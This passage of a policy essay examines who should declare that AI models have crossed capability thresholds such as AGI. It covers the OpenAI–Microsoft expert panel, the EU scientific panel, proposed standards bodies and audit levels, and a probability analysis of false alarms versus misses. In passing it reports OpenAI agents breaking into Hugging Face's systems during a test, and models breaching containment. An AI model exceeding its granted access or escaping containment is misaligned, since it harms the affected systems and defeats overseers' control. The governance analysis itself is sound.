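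Under the new agreement with Microsoft that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A great deal of money depended on the verdict. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end on verification or after 2030, whichever came first. Its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to the models through its Azure cloud service, would also last only until AGI. Microsoft could use the models and products through 2032 in any case.

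These incentives were the reverse of those in the safety frameworks. A developer that declares a dangerous capability takes on burdens, whereas OpenAI would have freed itself from payments by declaring AGI. Microsoft had reason to want a late declaration, although its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI would also have given it a share of the gains from an early one. The panel was therefore a safeguard against a false alarm. It could do nothing about a miss, because under the announced terms it had no role until OpenAI declared AGI.

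The companies never published the panel's members, criteria or voting rule. They also didn't say who would choose the experts or whether either side could appeal. In a joint statement in February 2026, they said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been met were unchanged, but outsiders could not tell whether that definition was still the profit test.

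On 27 April 2026, just under six months after announcing the panel, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Its payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the terms the same way. No public record shows that OpenAI ever declared AGI under the contract or that the panel ever ruled.

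OpenAI said the amendment was meant to bring certainty and greater predictability. Neither company blamed the panel, and they had other things to settle, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. Still, they chose a date over a verdict. A date works for payments but would not work for a safety duty, because the danger depends on what a model can do, and nobody knows when that will change.

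### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has a panel with published members and rules, though it has less power than the one in the contract. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. One of its jobs is to flag dangerous models that the Act's compute test has missed.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission selects up to 60 experts for the panel from people who answer a public call. It must try to include at least one national of every EU country and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any of them. Nationals of those countries must fill four-fifths of the seats. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They recommend a chair from among themselves, and the Commission makes the appointment.

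Members serve in a personal capacity, as geologists do, but under much stricter conflict-of-interest rules. Throughout their term, they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must publicly declare any interest, including those of close family, that someone might reasonably think compromises them. The AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules.

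The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and give the facts and reasons behind it. Any member can start preparing an alert, but adopting it takes a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a full panel. Being absent therefore has the same effect as voting against.

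The AI Office then has two weeks to evaluate the alert and decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when that information arrives. It can demand documents, test the model, or require the provider to reduce the risk. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as posing systemic risk, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. But the AI Office may also close the alert without acting. The regulation requires it to give reasons when it refuses a panel request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert.

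So the panel only puts a question to the Commission, whose answer is the declaration. A geological subcommission similarly sends its proposals to a higher body, but there the vote is at least published even if the proposal is rejected.

### Has the panel issued an alert?

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts from August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began, until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. But it did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for ten of those twelve months.

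No alert has become public since then either. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) describes the panel's work so far and mentions no alert. After a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which companies lost control of their models, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions covered every case of a model breaching containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. At the November meeting, members were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control.

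There has probably been no alert, though one could have been issued confidentially, since the regulation doesn't expressly require publication. The lack of an alert isn't necessarily a failure, because OpenAI had already labelled Astra as Critical itself and the AI Office could question the companies without one. But it means nobody has yet seen how the Commission would respond to an alert.

### Seeing confidential evidence

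A panel is useful only if it can see what the developer sees. In the EU, the panel member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company if a third of the panel agrees. If the AI Office decides the request is necessary and proportionate, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see the documents. The other 57 members of a full panel could then have to vote on an alert based on three colleagues' account of evidence they can't read themselves.

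That is uncomfortable, though expert bodies often work this way. Voters on the full International Commission on Stratigraphy (ICS) also rely on specialists, but any of them could, in principle, examine the rock themselves.

In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues describe in more detail what outsiders would need to see. They want private auditors to check companies' safety and security claims, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much readers can trust the result.

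| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can see | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, used from outside with some filters off, plus a few internal documents | Yes, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | Part of the inner workings of key systems, with all safeguards removable, plus decision records and staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026, given investment |
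| AAL-3 | Several years | The full inner workings of all models, with authority to examine anything of concern | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough of the systems, hardware and management to detect active deception | Not yet |

The first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are unlikely to expose fraud. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

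A panel would have to word its rulings to fit the assurance level of the audit behind them. An AAL-1 audit might support a ruling that one product had not crossed a threshold, but it could not support the same ruling about the whole company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can give a flagship product a clean result while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. The worry is realistic because Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI ruled that it had crossed the Critical threshold.

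Findings also go out of date. Connecting a model to a new tool or loosening a filter can change what it does, so Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list its assumptions and lapse when they no longer hold. This seems most important when a panel rules that a capability threshold has not been crossed, because the same model could cross it months later with better tools.

Companies object that outsiders could leak their secrets. Supporters of a panel reply that companies already show their financial records to auditors and possible buyers, and let hired hackers test their networks. The most sensitive material could stay on company premises, where a few auditors bound by strict confidentiality agreements would read it. OpenAI's decision to let assessors work inside the company also suggests that access is negotiable. A company can withdraw access it grants voluntarily, but the Commission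 has had legal power to demand access since August 2026.

### A small pool of experts

Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of those who do have worked for or alongside the companies. The EU found 60 members for its panel, most of them academics, according to the European Commission. But the same names recur. Seven of the 60 also co-wrote the auditing paper, and one of those seven, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

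The auditing paper lists two of the seven as affiliated with METR and Apollo Research, which OpenAI has since named as assessors working inside the company. This is no sign of misconduct, and either person may have changed jobs. But the conflict rule, which plainly covers a member's own contract with a developer, doesn't specify what happens when the member's employer holds the contract.

The organisations that test models are scarce too. The AI Office is developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from developers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop on the plan, for which the Office selected 20 organisations from those that applied. The AI Office's own evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its new powers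 began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The pay rules make the shortage worse. The EU pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Read literally, the regulation provides no pay for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative, which is when the panel's independence from the Office would matter most.

Supporters can reply that small expert communities routinely manage conflicts of interest, and that a declared tie to an evaluator does much less damage than a salary from the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people moving between companies and auditing, in either direction. These would help, but each added restriction leaves fewer people to choose from. A panel could also let specialists with ties give evidence while others vote. Financial independence would not remove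 every bias, though, because experts without financial ties may still have spent years arguing for one answer. In the Anthropocene dispute, most of the bias that people complained of had nothing to do with money.

### Hassabis's standards body and the risk of capture

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would depend more openly on the industry. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under government oversight. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. AI companies would probably provide most of the money, because attracting good staff and running large tests are expensive.

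The proposal combines benchmark scores with expert judgement. The body would choose the benchmarks, and a model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would then let the body test the model for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. The body would update the tests perhaps every quarter at first, replacing any that were outdated or too easy. Models below the thresholds would be exempt, which would protect start-ups and universities.

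At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. (Fortune (2026) reported at least 30 days, but the essay gives 30 days as the maximum.) Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the situation were serious enough. Hassabis wanted the body to be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

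Leaders of the companies the body would oversee supported the idea. Peers, in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters, along with several technology investors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all wanted outside testing before release and a body that could restrict models it judged too dangerous. This agreement makes the plan more likely to happen, but it may also mean that the companies don't expect the body to rule against them often.

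The body could be subject to capture, where a regulator comes to see things as the industry does, because companies would pay its costs and help write its first tests. Established companies could also steer it towards rules that newcomers can't afford. Hassabis partly addresses this by proposing that the body eventually develop its own secret tests without the companies' help. A compulsory fee would be safer than voluntary payments, because no company could punish an unwelcome ruling by giving less. The essay leaves open who would appoint the board, which may matter more than who pays.

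Brundage and colleagues face the same problem with auditors, because companies would normally choose and pay them. They want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards governments would approve. It would be similar to the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

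Government control creates a different risk of capture. The AI Office helps run the EU panel's secretariat, which manages members' conflicts of interest. The Commission picks the members and the chair, and if it wanted good relations with American companies, it could choose cautious people. Public declarations and fixed terms make this harder but don't rule it out.

### What a panel may say, and who has to listen

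The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is freer to speak than any of these bodies, but its findings have the least legal force. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they can inform policy but can't tell governments which policies to adopt.

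The 40 members of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, and the UN can't review or veto their findings. The panel's first brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), examined the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. This sounds very much like a declaration that a threshold had been crossed, but it obliged nobody to act, because no law or contract had attached a duty to the panel's findings.

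The panel could publish a similar assessment that AI had reached some dangerous level of ability, but it could not classify a company's model in law or order anyone to stop using it. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, which gives it no evident right to demand confidential test results. Even this limited role met resistance. The Inquirer quotes an American objection that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and a complaint that the selection process lacked transparency.

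An American body would face the problem of getting foreign companies to submit to it. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* asks why they would, and notes that China wants a global organisation open to all countries. Access to the American market would give companies that sell there a strong reason to submit, but it would do little to restrain a model that a foreign developer used only at home.

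*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a board that would oversee AGI development if the US government took it over, without arguing for or against a takeover. Congress would give this board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block important steps, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. The project would have to halt at predefined risk thresholds, and staff would report to the board at lower thresholds to give it some warning. Anyone who disagreed on safety could remain anonymous and have a representative argue their case.

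Such a board would have the evidence and authority that other panels lack, but it might not be independent. It would belong to a government project that was probably racing a foreign rival, so the government would be judging its own work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes to limit this conflict of interest with internal auditors and a team that estimates the risks separately from the people managing them. These measures are sensible, but everyone involved would still work for the same project.

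Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert from the EU panel, but it does not have to. The Act's introduction, however, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*). An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check those claims, including compute use and test results.

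Defenders of advisory panels can reply that unelected experts shouldn't make the final decision on shutting down a product worth billions. Elected governments are accountable for such decisions, and courts can review them. But a panel can have influence without a veto if officials have to explain why they disagree with it. The EU could get much of this benefit by requiring the AI Office to publish its reasons whenever it closes an alert, with confidential details removed. A stronger version would put the panel's ruling into effect automatically unless a named official overturned it, with reasons, before a fixed deadline.

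## The view that no single crossing should be declared

Some researchers doubt, especially in the case of AGI, that there is a single crossing for a panel, a developer or a formula to identify. AI improves at different tasks at very different rates, so they think any date for AGI's arrival is arbitrary and a yes-or-no ruling leaves out most of what people need to know.

### Why the date would be arbitrary

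The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this case in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which left no doubt that it worked once it exploded and changed world politics almost immediately. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and slow to have an effect.

Kapoor and Narayanan's example was o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use other tools while it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. They suspect the two camps had different kinds of work in mind. General ability turns into useful products faster in some fields than in others, so AI might automate most of one profession years before it could do the same in another.

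They also find a flaw in each common way of defining AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, which depends on the world as well as the model. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe from outside. The most common ones rely on benchmark scores, which encourages companies to build models that score well but aren't much use elsewhere.

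Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event". Businesses would still have to work out how to use the system, which took decades with electricity and computing. The declaration also would not establish how dangerous the system was. They distinguish capability, which is a property of the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do.

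The argument is stronger on economics than on danger, because a capable enough system can gain power that no one meant it to have. For example, OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had chosen to give them when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that the world needs early warning of AI that can rapidly improve itself, which they point out could come before or after AGI. Their objection to one grand threshold doesn't rule out narrower ones.

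Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly recommends dropping the term AGI (Toner 2026). She would ask anyone who expects a sudden change to name the milestone they think will cause it, such as fully automated AI research, and explain why it would.

### The Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already proposed replacing the single endpoint with a scale modelled on the standard levels of driving automation. They grade a system on how well it does a task compared with people (performance) and how wide a range of tasks it can do that well (generality).

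| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online jobs |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
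| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Each system is compared with people who have the skill in question, so its written English is judged only against that of fluent, literate adults. The tasks are mental and include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. A system can earn a grade through tests alone, before anyone deploys it.

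The scale allows for uneven ability. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall. They wanted developers to publish these task-by-task ratings for every model. They put autonomy on a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people can choose to grant less. This is similar to Kapoor and Narayanan's distinction between capability and power.

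The scheme by Morris and colleagues doesn't specify which tasks count or how many a system must pass. Suppose a test has 200 tasks and a system matches the median skilled adult on 170 of them, or 85%. The system is Competent AGI if the pass mark is 80%, but still Emerging AGI if it is 90%. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level fits most earlier ideas of AGI. They expected the right pass mark to be very high but below 100%, and called it an open research question.

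According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Google DeepMind's scheme has several levels of performance but classes generality only as narrow or general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they proposed levels for generality as well. Google DeepMind has since built on its scheme with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which sets out the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

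### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is a more exact attempt. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It measures these abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities. The paper uses ten of them, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

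Each ability breaks down into smaller ones. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. GPT-4 earned both points for arithmetic and one each for algebra and probability, which gave it 4%.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
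| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
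| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps. For instance, a model that can take in a very long text at once seems to remember a project, but this method is inefficient and fails when the work lasts for weeks.

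Two systems can have the same total score but very different abilities. Suppose a hypothetical System A scores 7% on each of the ten abilities, while System B scores 10% on each of the first five in the table, 0% on memory storage, 8% on retrieval, 6% on vision, and 3% each on hearing and speed. Both total 70%. System A would be mediocre across the board but able to learn on the job, whereas System B would excel at the first five abilities but retain nothing new from one day to the next. A government worried about AI helping to design weapons would want to know about B first, while one worried about office jobs might care more about A.

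If a law required tighter security for systems scoring 72% or more, a system at 70% could trigger the requirement by learning to keep a beat and judge simple musical patterns. Each skill is worth one point, but neither would be a sensible reason to tighten security.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend publishing the whole profile of scores alongside the total. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on memory storage, which they compare to amnesia. They also define several dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or carry out all of AI research. Some of these could arrive before AGI, so waiting for a high total could mean acting too late.

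### Rival lines at one company

Even two founders of Google DeepMind use different tests. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the Levels paper, calls a system "Minimal AGI" if it can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports his estimate from 25 November, which he called provisional.

Demis Hassabis uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed a much harder test for it. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed four years later. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years.

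Hardly anyone could pass the 1911 test, so a system might meet Legg's standard well before it met Hassabis's. A system like B, with superb reasoning but no lasting memory, might instead derive relativity while still being unable to do what an ordinary employee does in their second week at work. Because ability is uneven, the choice of test can change both which system crosses the threshold first and when.

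### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after ruling that the model had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later decide that AGI had been created around then, perhaps with Astra. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, he agreed with the interviewer that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

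On 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Huang had a commercial interest, since Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips. He had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Fortune (2026). He was responding to an unusual test proposed by the podcaster Lex Fridman, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion.

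Neither Huang nor Brockman named a test in September, so the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared Astra with tests that other people had proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the premise that no test is generally accepted. Proposed tests include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which requires a machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed a clearer rule, under which success at eight or more of ten very different tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

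The evidence was uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics test, 72.6% on a computer-use test and 41.4% on an automation test. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the aim and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how testers connected it. The only evidence on the imitation game came from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed abilities.

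The AGI Society also points out that a model can be given credit for another model's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of the internal model's ability to find such results, not Astra's. An expert body ruling on AGI would have to specify which system its ruling covered.

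Researchers disagreed, often about different things. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought there was no stable definition to judge Astra by. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, saw meaningful progress but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

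Musser's *Scientific American* article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes a similar spread of views among people who have worked on the idea for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things, however poorly. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power to learn. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, found that Astra worked faster than a person but lacked a creative spark, and called the human level "an arbitrary point".

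In 2023, Agüera y Arcas first declared, with Peter Norvig, that AGI had arrived. Cowen judged o3 to be AGI in 2025, and Huang declared AGI twice in 2026. These claims span three years and very different systems, which is good evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan's view that there is no obvious moment when AGI arrives.

Their prediction that a declaration would change little was also fairly accurate. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that even the stock market did not react. But a declaration has consequences if somebody has attached them. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once attached consequences to AGI, but by September it no longer did. OpenAI's concern about the same model's hacking ability had already led to tighter security inside the company. The narrow finding about hacking, unlike the claim about AGI, had a stated threshold and a list of required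 responses.

### Why duties still need a moment

Supporters of formal declarations can accept that AGI is a poor threshold and still ask when a duty starts, because a developer needs to know whether to lock down a model today. A scale doesn't remove that question, since duties could start at any of its boundaries. The Levels scheme has six levels and therefore five boundaries, so a law that tied duties to each boundary would need five kinds of ruling instead of one.

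Someone would also have to assign the grades. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone score a system by hand, using the best tests available, and expect people to judge whether the grader was reasonable. That is fine for public debate, but if a legal duty began at 60% and one grader gave a model 58% and another 61%, a court would need to know whose score counted.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, treats this as a question about institutions. The paper compares five families of definition by who wrote them, who gains from them, who certifies results and who may revise them. It then tests a typical claim, that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many tasks, against evidence from 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim. The systems rated as Emerging under the Levels scheme, the ten-ability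 definition and the ARC tests did not support the claim, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so other people might score some definitions differently. But the main point, that whoever chooses the definition of AGI used in a law largely decides whether a system counts as AGI, doesn't depend on the scores.

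One advantage of a graded system is that some duties can grow with the score. If a regulator charged a safety fee that rose with every point, a two-point grading error would change the fee only slightly. With a single threshold, the same error could impose a whole set of duties or leave them all out. Scaling by score wouldn't work for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a company may release a model.

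Ability doesn't always grow gradually, either. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that both models scored below 0.5%. ARC Prize's listed results from 7 October to 20 November 2026 include scores on that test for nine models. Four scored above 97% and five below 6%, so thresholds of 20% and 80% would have sorted them identically. The test covers only part of intelligence, and the set-up affects the scores. Still, for some narrow skills the choice of threshold may matter much less than it does for AGI.

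Geologists who preferred to call the Anthropocene an event made an argument similar to Kapoor and Narayanan's. Farming and industry changed different regions at different times, just as AI reaches human level on different tasks at different times, and a single date hides this variation. Both groups would rather describe a long process than decide when it started.

The comparison with geology fails because the two rulings serve different purposes. No duty depends on the geologists' term, so geologists can wait to see how a change turns out. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think that people can only meaningfully identify AGI in retrospect. But a safety duty has to begin before the harm, when nobody has hindsight.

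Regulators can also deal with unevenness by giving each dangerous ability its own threshold, test and date. System B could then face strict rules on weapons research years before anyone agreed whether it was AGI. Geologists can't similarly give each continent its own epoch, because the geological time scale is meant to be the same everywhere.

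## How strong the evidence must be before a crossing is declared

A body that must decide before any harm occurs will rarely be certain, so it matters who carries the burden of proof. The body can treat a threshold as uncrossed until somebody proves that a model has crossed it, or it can apply a rule-out standard and treat the threshold as crossed until somebody shows that it hasn't been. Anthropic applied a rule-out standard when it put its ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

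### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Both views amount to setting a minimum probability for declaring a crossing, and a short calculation shows what that minimum should be. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss, and assume a correct ruling adds no loss.

If the body declares a crossing, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it doesn't, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. It should declare when the second figure is larger, which works out as:

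*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm (some needless security work and lost sales) and a miss does 9, the body should declare a crossing whenever the probability that the threshold has been crossed is above 10%. At 11%, it should therefore declare a crossing, even though such declarations would usually be wrong.

By the same formula, a body that demands proof and waits until it is 95% sure acts as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. Hardly anyone would defend that ratio for a model that might help people make weapons. A standard near 50% is easier to defend for a ruling with only financial effects, like the one on AGI in OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft.

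### What one test result does to the odds

Suppose the body thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold, and runs a test. The test catches 80% of true crossings but also gives a positive result for 20% of models that haven't crossed.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have crossed the threshold, and the test would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 180 of the other 900. So 80 of the 260 flagged models, or about 31%, would have crossed. A flagged model is probably still below the threshold, but 31% is well over 10%, so the body should declare a crossing. After a negative result, the chance that a model has crossed is 20 in 740, or 2.7%, so the body shouldn't declare one.

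These figures also determine how much the test is worth. Declaring a crossing for all 1,000 models would mean a loss of 900 units from false alarms, and declaring none would mean a loss of 900 from misses. Following the test means a loss of 180 units from false alarms and 180 from the 20 misses, or 360 in total. The test saves 540 units, so it is worth running if the burden of testing each model is less than about half the loss from one false alarm.

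The weak point in this calculation is the 80% and 20% rates, which the body would have to estimate. Doctors can measure such rates by trying a new test on patients whose illness they have confirmed some other way, but nobody has a comparable collection of AI models known to have crossed a dangerous threshold. If the false-positive rate were really 40%, a positive result would raise the probability to only 18%.

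### Why people who agree on the evidence can disagree on the ruling

Three people could accept all of those numbers and still rule differently, because they disagree about how bad a miss would be.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Declares above | After a positive result (31%) | After a negative result (2.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | No | No |
| 9 times as high | 10% | Yes | No |
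| 99 times as high | 1% | Yes | Yes |

Only the person in the middle row would change the ruling because of the test. The other two would rule the same way whatever a test of this quality showed, so any disagreement between them about the ruling would not come from the results, even if they argued about the results at length.

They could also start from different probabilities. Somebody who thought the chance was 1% before the test would put it at about 4% after a positive result, while the others would put it at 31%.

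A developer bears most of the losses from a false alarm, while people outside the company suffer most of the harm from a miss. Even an honest company that used only its own losses in the formula would therefore demand stronger evidence than the public would want. This seems a good reason for legislators to set the ratio of *M* to *F*, which is a value judgement, and leave the deciding body to estimate *p*.

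### The argument for a rule-out standard

One argument for a rule-out standard is that, under the formula, a small probability of a crossing is enough to declare one if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The other is that a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than its success. A model that really breaks into a system has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability and have failed because of poor tools, too little time or a habit of refusing. Counting failures as proof of safety would therefore produce many misses.

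The usual objection is that no test can bring the probability of a crossing to zero, and testers will be able to rule out less as models improve. Eventually every new model will count as having crossed, and the ruling will no longer distinguish the dangerous models from the rest. OpenAI's planning had already moved some way in this direction by December 2025.

This is a good objection to a rule-out standard that doesn't set a number. If a body defined "ruled out" as a probability below 5%, for example, it would be treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and people could debate that ratio. A developer would also know what it had to show. But both sides need tests good enough to change the probability estimate, and AI tests have a mixed record on this.

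### The set-up can matter as much as the model

Elicitation is testers' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a model's results can depend on it. The benchmark's makers first tried its turn-based games on about 500 members of the public to see how many actions people need.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's own features, which carry over the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both at six reasoning-effort settings.

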